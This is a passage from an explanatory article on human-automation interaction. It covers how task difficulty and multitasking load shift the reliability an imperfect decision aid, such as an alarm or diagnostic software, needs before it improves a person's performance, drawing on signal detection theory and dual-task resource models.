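# How task difficulty and workload change the reliability a decision aid needs to be useful

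## What break-even reliability means for a decision aid

A decision aid is a system that gives a diagnosis or recommendation to a person who can also see the underlying information. Examples include cockpit collision alerts and software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays. Almost all decision aids make mistakes, and a person using one may do better or worse than they would alone. The break-even reliability is the accuracy at which the person does equally well with or without the aid. Some researchers call it the crossover point, and many put it at about 70%, but there are reasons to think it varies with what the person is doing.

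An operator watches a gauge and presses a button when the reading leaves its safe range, while an alarm that is right 65% of the time monitors the same gauge. If she has nothing else to do, she can read the gauge continuously, so the alarm adds little, and its errors may lead her to abandon some correct readings. If she also has to steer a vehicle, she cannot watch the gauge continuously, and an alarm that catches a good share of the failures might be worth having despite its mistakes. But it might also make things worse, because every false alarm pulls her attention away from the steering, and once she has learned that the alarm misses failures, she has to keep checking the gauge anyway.

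Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran an experiment similar to the second half of this case. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place on a screen while they watched a gauge below it. The gauge was hard to monitor because the correct value and the permitted range changed every 30 seconds, and the students had to remember both while reading the needle. One group had no alarm, a second had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right 60% of the time. One of these two alarms erred only by sounding when nothing was wrong, and the other only by staying silent during a failure.

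### How to compute reliability

Reliability is the share of all cases, signal and no signal, that the aid classifies correctly. A signal is whatever the person is looking for, here a gauge out of range. When there is a signal, the aid either scores a hit by alerting or a miss by staying silent. When there is none, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, give the formula that most of this literature uses:

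reliability = (hits + correct rejections) ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms + correct rejections)

The table below applies it to five aids. The first is a worked example of 100 cases from *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler's 2024 dissertation on how people use imperfect alarms. The next two are the weak alarms in the joystick experiment. The last two come from Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, in which student pilots watched for air traffic conflicts while doing a tracking task.

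| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuler, worked example | 32 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 68/100 = 68% |
| Dixon and colleagues, false alarms only | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 48/80 = 60% |
| Dixon and colleagues, misses only | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 48/80 = 60% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, equal errors | 36 | 10 | 10 | 24 | 60/80 = 75% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, mostly false alarms | 42 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 60/80 = 75% |

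Both alarms were 60% reliable, but one sounded on 72 of the 80 trials and the other on 8. A reliability figure therefore leaves out how often an alarm sounds, which the user will notice within minutes.

The figure also depends on how many uneventful cases the researcher counts. Rein and colleagues asked whether Conflict Probe, a tool that warns air traffic controllers of aircraft on course to pass too close together, was accurate enough to put on the radar controller's screen. Its reliability was high enough when they counted every pair of aircraft that the tool had rightly ignored, and too low when they counted none. They also list an aid from a 2003 detection experiment that was 95% reliable but caught only 40% of the signals. Judging from these figures, a signal was present in about 4% of cases, so an alarm that never sounded would have been right about 96% of the time.

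Some studies don't define correct rejections. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes two alarms as 60% reliable. Each made four errors in a session with ten failures, which is evidently where the 60% comes from. That figure omits the time when nothing was wrong and the alarm was silent. So an aid described as 70% reliable in one study may be better or worse than one described as 70% reliable in another.

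Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), gets round part of this problem. It measures how well a person or an aid tells signal from noise, whatever their leaning towards yes or no. The calculation takes the hit rate (the share of signals that get an alert) and the false-alarm rate (the share of no-signal cases that get one), turns each into a position on the normal curve, and subtracts:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

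Schuler's example has a hit rate of 32/40, or 0.8, and a false-alarm rate of 24/60, or 0.4. The corresponding z values are 0.84 and −0.25, and d′ is the difference between them, 1.09. A d′ of zero means guessing, and Schuler treats 5 as close to perfect. Making an alarm sound more readily raises both rates and can leave d′ about the same. For example, of the two 75% alerts in the table, Wickens and Colcombe give a d′ of 1.33 for the one with equal misses and false alarms, and the same formula gives about 1.4 for the one that errs mostly by false alarms.

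### What the aid has to beat

A decision aid has to beat the unaided baseline, which is performance on the same task under the same conditions without the aid. The baseline changes with those conditions. In a 2005 study by Wickens and colleagues, student pilots flew a simulated drone while monitoring its system gauges. Pilots without an alarm detected every failure that occurred during quiet stretches of flight, taking about 7 seconds. When they were busy inspecting a target, they detected 92% of failures and took more than 11 seconds, so an aid would have a lower baseline to beat.

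The person with an aid gains on some cases and loses on others. In an air traffic conflict-detection task, Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found higher accuracy than in a manual condition when the aid was correct, and more errors than in the manual condition when the aid was wrong. Call the gain in accuracy on the first kind of case G, the loss on the second L, and the reliability r. Then

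aided accuracy − unaided accuracy = r × G − (1 − r) × L

and the difference is zero when r = L ÷ (G + L). If good advice adds as much as bad advice takes away, an aid breaks even at 50%. If good advice adds 15 percentage points and bad advice costs 35, the break-even reliability is 35/50, or 70%. This is a simplification, since people who see an aid fail often will follow it less, and G and L then both shrink. It does bring out that the break-even point is a fact about the person and the situation as much as about the aid. Anything that changes what good advice adds or what bad advice costs can move it.

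Researchers rarely observe G and L directly. Instead, they test an aid at two or more levels of reliability and find where the line through the scores crosses the baseline. The invented figures below show the percentage of cases that the operator with the gauge judges correctly.

| Situation | No aid | Aid right 60% of the time | Aid right 80% of the time | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
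| Gauge only | 80 | 76 | 84 | 70% |
| Steering as well, and the aid frees attention | 70 | 70 | 82 | 60% |
| Steering as well, and the aid needs checking | 70 | 64 | 72 | 75% |

In these figures, the 65% alarm lowers her performance by 2 points when she has only the gauge to watch. With steering added, it raises her performance by 3 points in the second row and lowers it by 4 in the third. The baseline fell by the same 10 points in both rows, so knowing that a second task makes people worse at the first is not enough to predict whether the break-even point will rise or fall. That also depends on how much the second task worsens performance with the aid.

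### Following an alert and trusting a silence

How much an aid helps or harms depends on how far its user goes by it. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, split this into two kinds of behaviour. Compliance is acting on the aid's alert. Reliance is taking no action while the aid is silent. Dependence is the general word and covers both. (Reliance is something that the person does, and reliability is a property of the aid. The words are unfortunately close.)

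The split between false alarms and misses matters because they should damage trust in different ways. False alarms lead people to doubt alerts, so they respond late or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses lead people to doubt silence, so they go back to watching the gauge. Wickens and colleagues tracked where pilots looked and found that those without an alarm spent 13% of their viewing time on the gauges. Pilots with a perfect alarm spent about 6%, while those with a miss-prone alarm spent about 19%, more than pilots with no alarm at all.

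In the joystick experiment, false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. Students whose alarm never missed a failure still neglected the joystick when the alarm was silent, presumably because they no longer trusted it at all.

### Why experimenters score two tasks

The aided task is the task that the aid gives advice on. A concurrent task is any other task that the person must do at the same time without the aid's advice. In a dual-task experiment, people do two tasks at once so that researchers can measure how much one task interferes with the other. The method is based on the premise that attention is limited, at least when both tasks need the eyes or the same mental effort. For example, an operator who has to watch a gauge while steering has less attention left for steering. Her steering should improve if an alarm lets her leave the gauge alone, and get worse if the alarm gives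 her more to check.

Dixon and colleagues computed joystick error only for the first 5 to 12 seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert had occurred. A student who trusted the alarm had no reason to look at the gauge during that time, so extra joystick error was a sign that the student was attending to it anyway.

The miss-prone alarm seemed fairly harmless on the gauge task, but students who had it did worse on the joystick. Their d′ on the gauge was 2.61, against 3.03 for students with no alarm, and with about eight people in each group the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed, but they kept up their gauge score by letting their joystick tracking slip. Their average joystick error was 182, compared with 98 and 131 for the groups with a perfect alarm and no alarm. It is unclear which of those two figures belongs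 to which group, because the text gives the larger error for the perfect alarm but describes that group as performing better. The group whose alarm gave false alarms did worst on both tasks, with a d′ of 2.04 and a joystick error of 243. The formal test compared the two weak alarms together against no alarm, and they were worse on both tasks. Scoring only the gauge would have suggested that a 60% reliable alarm does little harm if its errors are misses.

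People can also make the opposite trade. Someone who relies on a poor alarm to monitor the gauge may steer well but miss failures. How people trade depends partly on their instructions. Dixon and colleagues told students to give the two tasks equal priority, while Wickens and Colcombe told pilots to put slightly more emphasis on tracking. One aid can therefore have two break-even points, one for each task, and judging the aid overall requires deciding how much steering drift is as bad as one missed failure.

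To find out whether a second task moves the break-even point, an experimenter must also test some people on only the task the aid supports and others on both tasks, each with and without the aid, and preferably at several levels of reliability. Everybody in the joystick experiment did both tasks, so although it is good evidence that the 60% alarms fell short of break-even under that load, it cannot show how the same alarms would have affected a student who only had to watch the gauge.

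### Two claims about where the point moves

The first claim is that weak aids, those with reliability near or below the usual 70%, help on hard judgements and hurt on easy ones. Someone who is close to guessing has a lot to gain from advice that is right more often than not, and few correct answers to lose by following bad advice. For someone who is nearly always right, good advice adds almost nothing, and L is much larger than G. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tests the claim directly by varying both the difficulty of the judgement and the reliability of the aid in one experiment, in which 127 people performed a detection task with and without an aid.

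The second claim is that weak aids help under heavy multitasking and hurt when there is only one task. Wickens and colleagues gave the reasoning behind both claims in 2005. They distinguished the difficulty of the task itself from the load that other tasks impose, and expected automation to help more as either increased.

The second claim is disputed, and some of the evidence against it comes from the same paper. During quiet flight, every group of pilots found all the failures, and even the 60% alarms cut response time from about 7 seconds to about 3. When the pilots were busy, those whose alarm was prone to false alarms found 42% of the failures, while pilots with no alarm found 92%. The weak alarm therefore helped when pilots had little else to do and did serious harm when they were busy, which is the reverse of what the claim predicts. Each pilot saw only ten failures, though, so the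 percentages are based on few events.

Rein and colleagues' list of 34 comparisons from 12 studies shows a similar tendency. Only two of the studies found that people did worse with an aid than without one, and both gave participants several tasks at once. One of the two is apparently the journal version of the joystick experiment, and both come from the same research group. The list is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks, because the least reliable aids were tested under the heaviest workloads, so we can't separate the two effects. Eight of the ten comparisons in those two studies used aids that were right 60% or 64% of the time, while no single-task study tested an aid below 67%.

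## How the difficulty of a single task moves the break-even point in theory

Theory supports the claim that weak aids help on hard judgements and hurt on easy ones, but only for certain kinds of user. No aid can hurt a user who weighs its advice perfectly. A break-even point exists because people combine the aid's advice with their own judgement imperfectly, and where that point falls depends on the kind of mistake they make. In all the cases below, the person has only one task.

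### A user who weighs the evidence perfectly

Signal detection theory, the framework behind d′, treats a person's impression of each case as a reading on a scale. Signals tend to produce higher readings than non-signals, but the two overlap, and d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The person picks a cutoff and answers yes to any reading above it. If half of the cases are signals and the cutoff is midway between the averages, accuracy depends only on d′:

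accuracy = Φ(d′ ÷ 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of the normal curve that lies below x. Someone who is right 95% of the time therefore has a d′ of 3.29, and someone who is right 65% of the time has a d′ of 0.77. An aid that is right 75% of the time has a d′ of 1.35.

Suppose that the aid shows its own reading, and that its errors have nothing to do with the user's. The ideal user averages the two readings and gives more weight to the better source. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula for how well the two then do together:

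d′ of the team = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

The combined d′ is never smaller than the user's own d′ or the aid's. With the 75% aid, the ideal user's accuracy rises from 95% to about 96% on the easy task and from 65% to about 78% on the hard one. If the aid only guesses, its d′ is zero, so she gives it no weight and the combined d′ equals her own.

Most aids only alert or stay silent, so the user loses some of this information. The ideal user then uses two cutoffs, requiring less evidence of her own to answer yes after an alert and more after a silence. Calculated with the steps in *Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table*, her accuracy would be about 96% on the easy task and 76% on the hard one. Losing the graded reading lowers her accuracy by about two points on the hard task and hardly changes it on the easy one.

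Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most a yes/no aid could add to a person's accuracy, and a weak aid adds little. A person with a d′ of 1 is right about 69% of the time. An aid with the same d′ raises the team's d′ to about 1.3, or 74% correct. An aid with a d′ of 0.5, which is right about 60% of the time, raises it to only 1.08, or just under 71%. With an aid whose d′ is 2, the team reaches 2.06, so she might as well let the aid decide. Combining person and aid therefore helps most when the aid is about as accurate as its user, and her accuracy depends on how hard the task is.

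They also offer a shortcut for yes/no aids, which subtracts 0.3 × (d′ of the person) × (d′ of the aid) under the square root. It fits their calculations closely but fails when the aid's d′ is less than 0.3 times the person's. It then gives the team a lower d′ than the person alone, which can't happen with an ideal user.

### A user who sometimes just follows the aid

Now take a user who doesn't weigh anything. On a share p of cases she gives whatever answer the aid gives, and on the rest she ignores it. If h is her unaided accuracy and r is the aid's reliability, then

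aided accuracy = (1 − p) × h + p × r

If a person follows a decision aid on a fraction p of decisions and otherwise relies on her own judgment, her accuracy changes by p × (r − h), where r is the aid's reliability and h is her accuracy working alone. She breaks even when r = h. How often she follows the aid changes the size of the gain or loss but not the break-even point. A harder task lowers h, which lowers the break-even reliability.

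Suppose the aid is right 75% of the time and she follows it on 40% of cases. On the easy task, her accuracy falls from 95% alone to 87% with the aid. On the hard task, it rises from 65% to 69%. The aid and her habits are the same in both tasks, but the loss from wrong advice (L) and the gain from correct advice (G) differ. On the easy task, correct advice raises her accuracy by 2 points and wrong advice lowers it by 38. On the hard task, correct advice raises it by 14 points and wrong advice lowers it by 26.

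Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, considered a user who becomes less accurate when she spends time on advice and then rejects it. Alone she is right 60% of the time, and the aid is right 70% of the time. She accepts the advice on half of the cases. On the other half she is right only 40% of the time, because she has less time left to decide. Her overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 55%, which is worse than either she or the aid would manage alone. On these figures the aid would have to be right 80% of the time for her to break even. Time spent on advice can therefore raise the break-even point well above her unaided accuracy.

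A user who can tell good advice from bad can benefit even from an aid that is less accurate than she is. In an example from Lehner and colleagues, the aid is right 55% of the time and the user is right 60% of the time alone, but she accepts 90% of the aid's good advice and only 10% of its bad advice. She reaches 68% accuracy, even though she is right only 40% of the time after rejecting advice. Lehner and colleagues doubt that this ability is common, since someone who is less accurate than the aid can hardly be expected to spot its errors before she has worked on the problem herself.

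It may be more realistic to assume that she knows when she is unsure. Suppose that on the easy task she is sure of 90% of cases and gets 98% of those right, and is unsure of the other 10% and gets 68% of those right. Her unaided accuracy is still 95%. If she follows the 75% aid only when she is unsure, her accuracy rises to 95.7%. Her break-even reliability is her 68% accuracy on the cases where she follows the aid, not her 95% average. This is the main theoretical weakness in the claim that weak aids hurt on easy tasks. They hurt people who follow them indiscriminately, but may help people who follow them only on the few hard cases in an easy task.

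### When the aid fails on the same cases as the person

So far the aid has been right 75% of the time on both tasks. But cases that are hard for a person are often hard for an aid too. A blurred X-ray, for example, may be difficult for both the radiologist and the software to read. Suppose that the aid is right on 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, which is still 75% overall if the two are equally common. The accuracy of the user who follows it on 40% of cases now falls from 95% to 93% on easy cases and from 65% to 63% on hard ones, so the aid no longer helps on hard cases.

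Her average over all cases is 78% either way, compared with 80% alone. If she follows the aid equally often on both kinds of case, its pattern of errors changes where she gains and loses but not her overall result. An experiment that uses an aid with the same reliability at every level of difficulty can therefore show a benefit on hard cases that would disappear if the aid were less reliable on those cases.

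For a user who accepts only some of the advice, shared errors do lower overall accuracy. Rejecting bad advice helps only if she then gets the answer right herself, and she usually won't if the aid fails on the cases she finds hard. Lehner and colleagues call this effect small, but their comparison is uneven because they raise the user's accuracy after rejecting advice from 40% to 60% when they introduce shared errors. If it is 60% throughout, their formula gives an overall accuracy of 74% when her errors are unrelated to the aid's, and 67% when the aid gets right everything she would have got right. In the second case, she would do better to accept all of the advice and be right 70% of the time. Lehner and colleagues suggest that designing an aid to reason like a human expert may be a mistake.

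Elvers and ElRif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this with people who monitored a system alongside an alarm. The alarm's information was independent of the person's, partly independent of it, or dependent on it. The person and alarm together became less sensitive as their information overlapped more.

### A user who moves the cutoff by the wrong amount

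A user between the ideal user and the follower combines the aid's advice with her own evidence but gives the advice the wrong weight. Meyer and Kuchar describe this weight as the distance between her cutoffs after an alert and after a silence. If the distance is zero, she ignores the aid, and if it is very large, she always gives the aid's answer.

The ideal distance is somewhere in between, and the aid helps within a window around it. For a person who is right 69% of the time and an aid that is right 60% of the time, their equations give an accuracy of about 70.6% at the ideal distance. If she sets her cutoffs twice that far apart, her accuracy is 69.4%, about the same as without the aid. At three times the ideal distance, it drops to 66.9%, lower than without the aid.

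A user can give a decision aid too little weight or too much, and which mistake is worse depends on how accurate the aid is relative to her. With a weak aid, too little weight loses only a small benefit, while too much makes her less accurate than she would be alone. With a strong aid, too little weight is the worse mistake, because she could have done better by letting the aid decide. Making the task harder lowers her own accuracy, so a weak aid becomes relatively strong even though the aid itself hasn't changed.

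The ideal adjustment also depends on difficulty. After an alert from the 75% aid, the odds of a signal are 3 to 1. The user should ideally respond by moving her cutoff about 0.33 standard deviations on the easy task and about 1.43 on the hard one, because each step along her own scale carries less information on the hard task. A user who makes the same small adjustment on both tasks will use the aid about right on the easy task and badly underuse it on the hard one.

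A weak aid therefore does harm only when people give it too much weight. Meyer and Kuchar's review of earlier experiments suggests that people do overweight weak aids. People adjusted their cutoffs less than they should have for good aids, and kept responding to warnings unrelated to the state of the system. Similarly, Wickens and Colcombe write that people depend less on an aid as its reliability drops, but may keep depending on it below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

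### How real users compare with the ideal

Megan Bartlett, Jason McCarley and their colleagues have compared aided performance with a series of benchmarks, from the ideal user down to one who resolves disagreements with the aid at random. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments with 113 people in total. Participants decided whether a square of random dots had more orange or more blue. The majority colour made up about 52% of the dots. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, a figure participants saw in the instructions.

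On average, people were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have reached 93% by copying its answer every time. An ideal user with the same unaided accuracy and access to the aid's graded readings would have been right about 96% of the time. The table shows how far people's aided d′ was from each benchmark when Bartlett and McCarley pooled the three experiments.

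| Benchmark | How the user decides | People's d′ compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both readings, weighted by quality | 1.00 lower |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both readings equally | 0.92 lower |
| Optimal cutoffs | Moves her own cutoff by the ideal amount after each yes or no | 0.69 lower |
| No/no | Answers no only if she and the aid both would | 0.46 lower |
| Best decides | Leaves every case to whichever of the two is better | 0.29 lower |
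| Probability matching | Follows the aid on 93% of cases, the same as its reliability | 0.11 lower |
| Coin flip | Follows the aid on half of the cases where they disagree | 0.27 higher |

The last two are versions of the user who follows the aid in a share p of cases, with p set to 0.93 and 0.5. Following the aid makes no difference when the user and the aid agree. Real performance fell between the performance of these two versions.

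In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. People who saw the number gained no more than people who saw only the colour, although simply deferring to the aid when the number was high would have helped. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants may have been trying to save effort. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

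Later studies found the same inefficiency in other tasks, and sometimes more of it. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched X-ray images of bags for a knife with an aid that was again right 93% of the time. Their performance was closest to the coin flip, the least efficient benchmark, even when the experimenters changed the timing of the advice, how common knives were and how sure participants could be about what they were looking for. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people used a facial recognition system to help decide whether two faces matched. Performance was again closest to the least efficient benchmarks, and people with the system never did as well as the system on its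 own.

Little seems to help people use an aid more efficiently. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, presented the aid's judgements as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and two kinds of verbal description, and people used it poorly in every format. In a separate experiment she varied the aid's reliability, and people came close to the ideal only when the aid was right 60% of the time, a level at which the ideal user nearly ignores it. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people combine their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid do, so the problem isn't simply that people can't combine two opinions. Lehner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked greatly improved performance with it, which suggests that training could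 help.

*Leaving money on the table* found that performance was furthest from the ideal when the task was hardest and when the aid was most reliable. This is what one would expect if people adjusted their cutoffs by a similar amount in every situation.

These results are better evidence about strong aids than about the break-even point. An aid that is right 93% of the time, given to people who are right 84% of the time, is well above break-even under any of the strategies described here, so the shortfall comes from people using the aid too little. The evidence about which strategy people use, however, also applies to weaker aids.

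### What the strategy implies for the break-even point

Bartlett and McCarley could not tell from their data whether people move their cutoffs too little or follow the aid on a fixed share of cases, because models of the two fitted almost equally well. They preferred the first model, partly because the second fitted best when it treated each person's rate of following the aid as unrelated to anyone else's. They estimated that people moved their cutoff by 0.54 standard deviations after one of the aid's two answers and 0.60 after the other, when the ideal was 1.19.

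The two strategies lead to very different results when the aid is weak. Moving a cutoff changes a person's answer only when her own evidence is weak, so she keeps nearly all of the answers she is sure of. The table below compares the two strategies and the ideal for the 75% aid. The second row assumes that, at both levels of difficulty, she moves her cutoff by 0.57 standard deviations, the average of Bartlett and McCarley's two estimates.

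| User | Accuracy, easy task | Accuracy, hard task | Break-even reliability, easy | Break-even reliability, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the aid on 40% of cases | 87.0 | 69.0 | 95% | 65% |
| Moves her cutoff by 0.57 | 95.5 | 72.9 | 71% | 55% |
| Ideal, with graded readings | 96.2 | 78.1 | never worse off | never worse off |
| No aid | 95.0 | 65.0 | – | – |

The break-even point is lower on the hard task under both strategies. But moving the cutoff makes the aid slightly useful even on the easy task, where following it lowers her accuracy by 8 points. The 71% in the second row happens to be close to the usual 70%, but would differ for a task on which she was right 85% or 99% of the time. It would also be lower if she moved her cutoff less, and people probably do move it less for an aid they know is right only 75% of the time.

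Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tried to tell the strategies apart by varying difficulty. Participants judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present, and the readings for signal and noise were further apart for some groups than for others. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people chose at random on each case between adjusting their cutoff and deferring to the aid. Such a person's break-even point would lie between those of the two strategies in the table, from 71% to 95% on the easy task and from 55% to 65% on the hard one, depending on how often she deferred.

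## How a second task changes what an aid is worth

A person with one task benefits from an aid only if its advice improves her answers. When she has a second task, the aid can also reduce her workload, or add to it if she has to check its alerts. How much either effect matters depends on why her judgement suffers when she is busy. Psychologists have mostly explained that decline by treating attention as limited.

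### Judgements that more attention can and can't improve

Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, the technical report behind their 1979 journal article, compare a person doing two tasks with a farmer growing two crops. The farmer has a fixed amount of land, labour and fertiliser, so whatever he uses for corn he can't use for rice. The person has a fixed amount of "resources", meaning attention, memory and anything else that mental work uses. Her performance depends on the resources she invests and on things she can't change then, such as how clear the picture is and how much practice she has had.

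Norman and Bobrow argued in 1975 that extra resources improve performance by less and less until they make no difference. They called a process resource-limited if more resources would still help and data-limited if they wouldn't. Reading a gauge at a glance while steering is resource-limited, because a longer look would give a better reading. Reading a blurred X-ray is probably data-limited after ten minutes of study, since another ten minutes won't sharpen the image.

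If a judgement is data-limited, the user has already got what she can from the information in front of her, so an aid can improve her answers only by adding evidence, such as a reading from a second sensor. If the judgement is resource-limited, an aid can help even when it gives her nothing she couldn't see for herself. The alarm on the gauge uses the same reading the operator could check, but it can save her from looking, leaving her more attention for steering. Overlap between the aid's information and the user's therefore reduces the value of advice much less when she is too busy to look than when she has only one task.

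A second task also lowers the unaided baseline when it takes attention from a resource-limited judgement. Taking a little attention from a data-limited judgement does not change the baseline, so the break-even reliability on the aided task stays the same. An experimenter who adds a concurrent task and sees no change in the break-even point may have chosen a judgement that needed little attention.

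It is hard to tell which case applies. If someone neglects one task and does no better on the other, the second task looks data-limited. Navon and Gopher warn that she may have freed the wrong kind of resource. For example, an operator who gives up on a conversation may read her gauge no better, because she lacked time to look at it.

### How two tasks trade off

Navon and Gopher plot performance on one task against performance on the other and draw a curve through the best combinations a person can reach. The slope shows how much the person gains on one task by giving up a point on the other. If both tasks need the same resources in the same proportions, the curve is a straight line. If the tasks share no resources, the person can do their best on both at once, and the curve is a square corner.

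Most pairs of tasks fall in between. In one of Navon and Gopher's farming examples, picking eggplants takes five workers per tractor and harvesting potatoes takes one. A farmer who moves a tractor and a worker from potatoes to eggplants can halve his potato harvest without nearly doubling his eggplant harvest, because the second tractor has too few pickers. Similarly, an aid that frees a lot of visual attention may do little for a concurrent task that is short of some other resource.

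Where a person settles on the curve depends on how much she values each task, so two people with the same aid and abilities may use the freed attention differently.

A good aid moves the whole curve outwards, so the user can do better on both tasks. Two of Navon and Gopher's complications suggest how a poor aid could move it inwards. Coordinating tasks may take resources, and an aid that needs supervision is one more thing to coordinate. People also can't always choose what to attend to. If an alarm is loud enough, even a user who has decided to ignore it will lose some attention to each false alarm.

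The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that capacity may grow under load because a demanding situation raises arousal. If so, a moderate second task would lower unaided performance less than it would if capacity were fixed, and an aid would have less to restore. Navon and Gopher doubt that capacity grows much. They think people who seem to find extra capacity for a new task are usually using resources that the old task left idle.

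### Which tasks compete

Navon and Gopher did not specify what the separate resources are. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, distinguishes them in four ways. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and making a response. Spatial work uses different resources from verbal work, and hearing uses different resources from seeing. Within vision, the central vision that people use for reading uses different resources from the wide-field vision that helps them keep a car in its lane. Two tasks interfere more if they draw on the same resources.

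Wickens and his colleagues turned this into a simple score. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets another point for each dimension, out of four, on which the tasks compete. Suppose steering is easy, reading the gauge is difficult, and the two compete on all four dimensions. The pair scores 7 out of 8. If the operator trusts an alarm enough to stop looking at the gauge, only the 1 point for steering is left. If she checks the gauge after every alert, the score goes back to 7 each time, and the alarm saves her effort only while it is silent.

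Across nine combinations of road and display in a driving simulator, a version of this score accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to hazards and 92% of the variation in how they did a task inside the car. It predicted lane keeping badly, partly because drivers protected their steering at the expense of the other tasks. Wickens points out that the score does not show which task will suffer, and that it is meant for comparing conditions rather than predicting a level of performance. It could indicate which of two aids frees more attention, but it can't give a break-even reliability.

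Wickens also distinguishes people with spare capacity, who can take on more work without doing worse, from people who are overloaded. This distinction gives the best theoretical reason for expecting weak aids to help only under heavy multitasking. An aid whose main benefit is saved work can't help someone who already has attention to spare, but its errors can still mislead her. Once she is overloaded, the saved work may help her more than the errors hurt. However, researchers can't easily say in advance where overload begins, because they have no single scale for the demands of different tasks.

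Some researchers doubt that tasks interfere because they compete for limited resources. Navon himself later argued in *Resources* that many effects psychologists attribute to limited resources are equally likely without them. Navon and Miller (1986) suggest in *The Role of Outcome Conflict in Dual-Task Interference* that the outcome of the processing for one task can conflict with the processing for the other. Wickens accepts that such confusion also occurs, for example when people read digits for one task while remembering digits for another. On this account, an aid that gives its advice as numbers could disrupt a concurrent task that uses numbers, even if the advice needs little attention. Changing the format of the advice might then help more than making the aid more reliable.

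### How load can lower or raise the break-even point

A second task can lower the break-even point by lowering the user's unaided accuracy. For a user who sometimes just follows the aid, the break-even point falls by the same amount as unaided accuracy.

But a second task also makes the aid's mistakes harder to catch. An operator with nothing else to do can easily check every alert against the gauge, while a busy operator either lets errors through or takes time from her other task. How much checking interferes with the other task depends partly on the layout of the displays. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, cite an experiment in which people tracked a target while responding to events on another display. They did worse only when the two displays were more than 6.4 degrees of visual angle apart.

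Operators under high demand can fall back on doing one task at a time and neglect the others for too long, which Wickens and Dixon (2002) call cognitive tunnelling in *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*. An operator who tunnels on steering won't check the alarm at all, so she will repeat its errors, and one who tunnels on an alert will let the vehicle drift. In drone simulations, theories based on single-task switching, a common pool of attention and separate resources each explained some of the results, but none explained them all.

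An aid can improve performance on one task while harming it on another, as in this invented example. Without an aid, a busy operator judges 70% of gauge cases correctly and scores 60% on a concurrent task. She then gets an aid that is right 65% of the time. If she follows it on every case, her gauge accuracy falls to 65%, but the attention this frees raises her score on the concurrent task by 10 points. If she checks every alert instead, she gains 2 points on the gauge and loses 5 on the concurrent task.

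| What she does | Aided task | Concurrent task | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the aid | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Follows the aid on every case | 65 | 70 | 135 |
| Checks every alert | 72 | 55 | 127 |

When only the gauge task counts, following the aid is a mistake and checking it is worthwhile. But when performance on both tasks is added together, following the aid is better than having no aid, and checking it is worse.

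If she follows the aid on every case, her accuracy on the aided task equals its reliability, r. She breaks even on that task when r is 70%. On the sum, she breaks even when r + 70 = 130, so r is 60%. The 65% aid is therefore below break-even by one measure and above it by the other. This depends on how much each task matters:

break-even reliability = unaided accuracy on the aided task − w × gain on the concurrent task

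where w is the value of a point on the concurrent task compared with a point on the aided one. If w is 1, the break-even reliability is 60%. If a point on the concurrent task is worth only half as much, it is 65%, and this aid makes no difference. If a missed gauge failure would be a disaster and a little drift hardly matters, w is close to zero and the break-even reliability is close to 70%.

The 10-point gain is an assumption. According to the resource theories, the gain would be zero if the second task were data-limited, if it needed a different resource from the one the aid frees, or if the operator already had attention to spare. The break-even reliability would then be 70% by either measure.

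The formula also assumes that she keeps following an aid that is wrong in 35% of cases. Many people would notice the errors and start checking. The students with the miss-prone alarm in the joystick experiment did much the same, which made their tracking worse.

Load can raise the break-even point for an operator who checks the aid's alarms. Suppose checking gains her 2 points on the gauge whether or not she has a second task, but loses her 5 points on the second task when she has one. The 65% aid is then above break-even when the gauge is her only task and below it when she is busy. To break even under load, the aid would have to be more reliable, so that she gained more from it or had fewer false alarms to check.

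### When the best strategy is to leave the aid off

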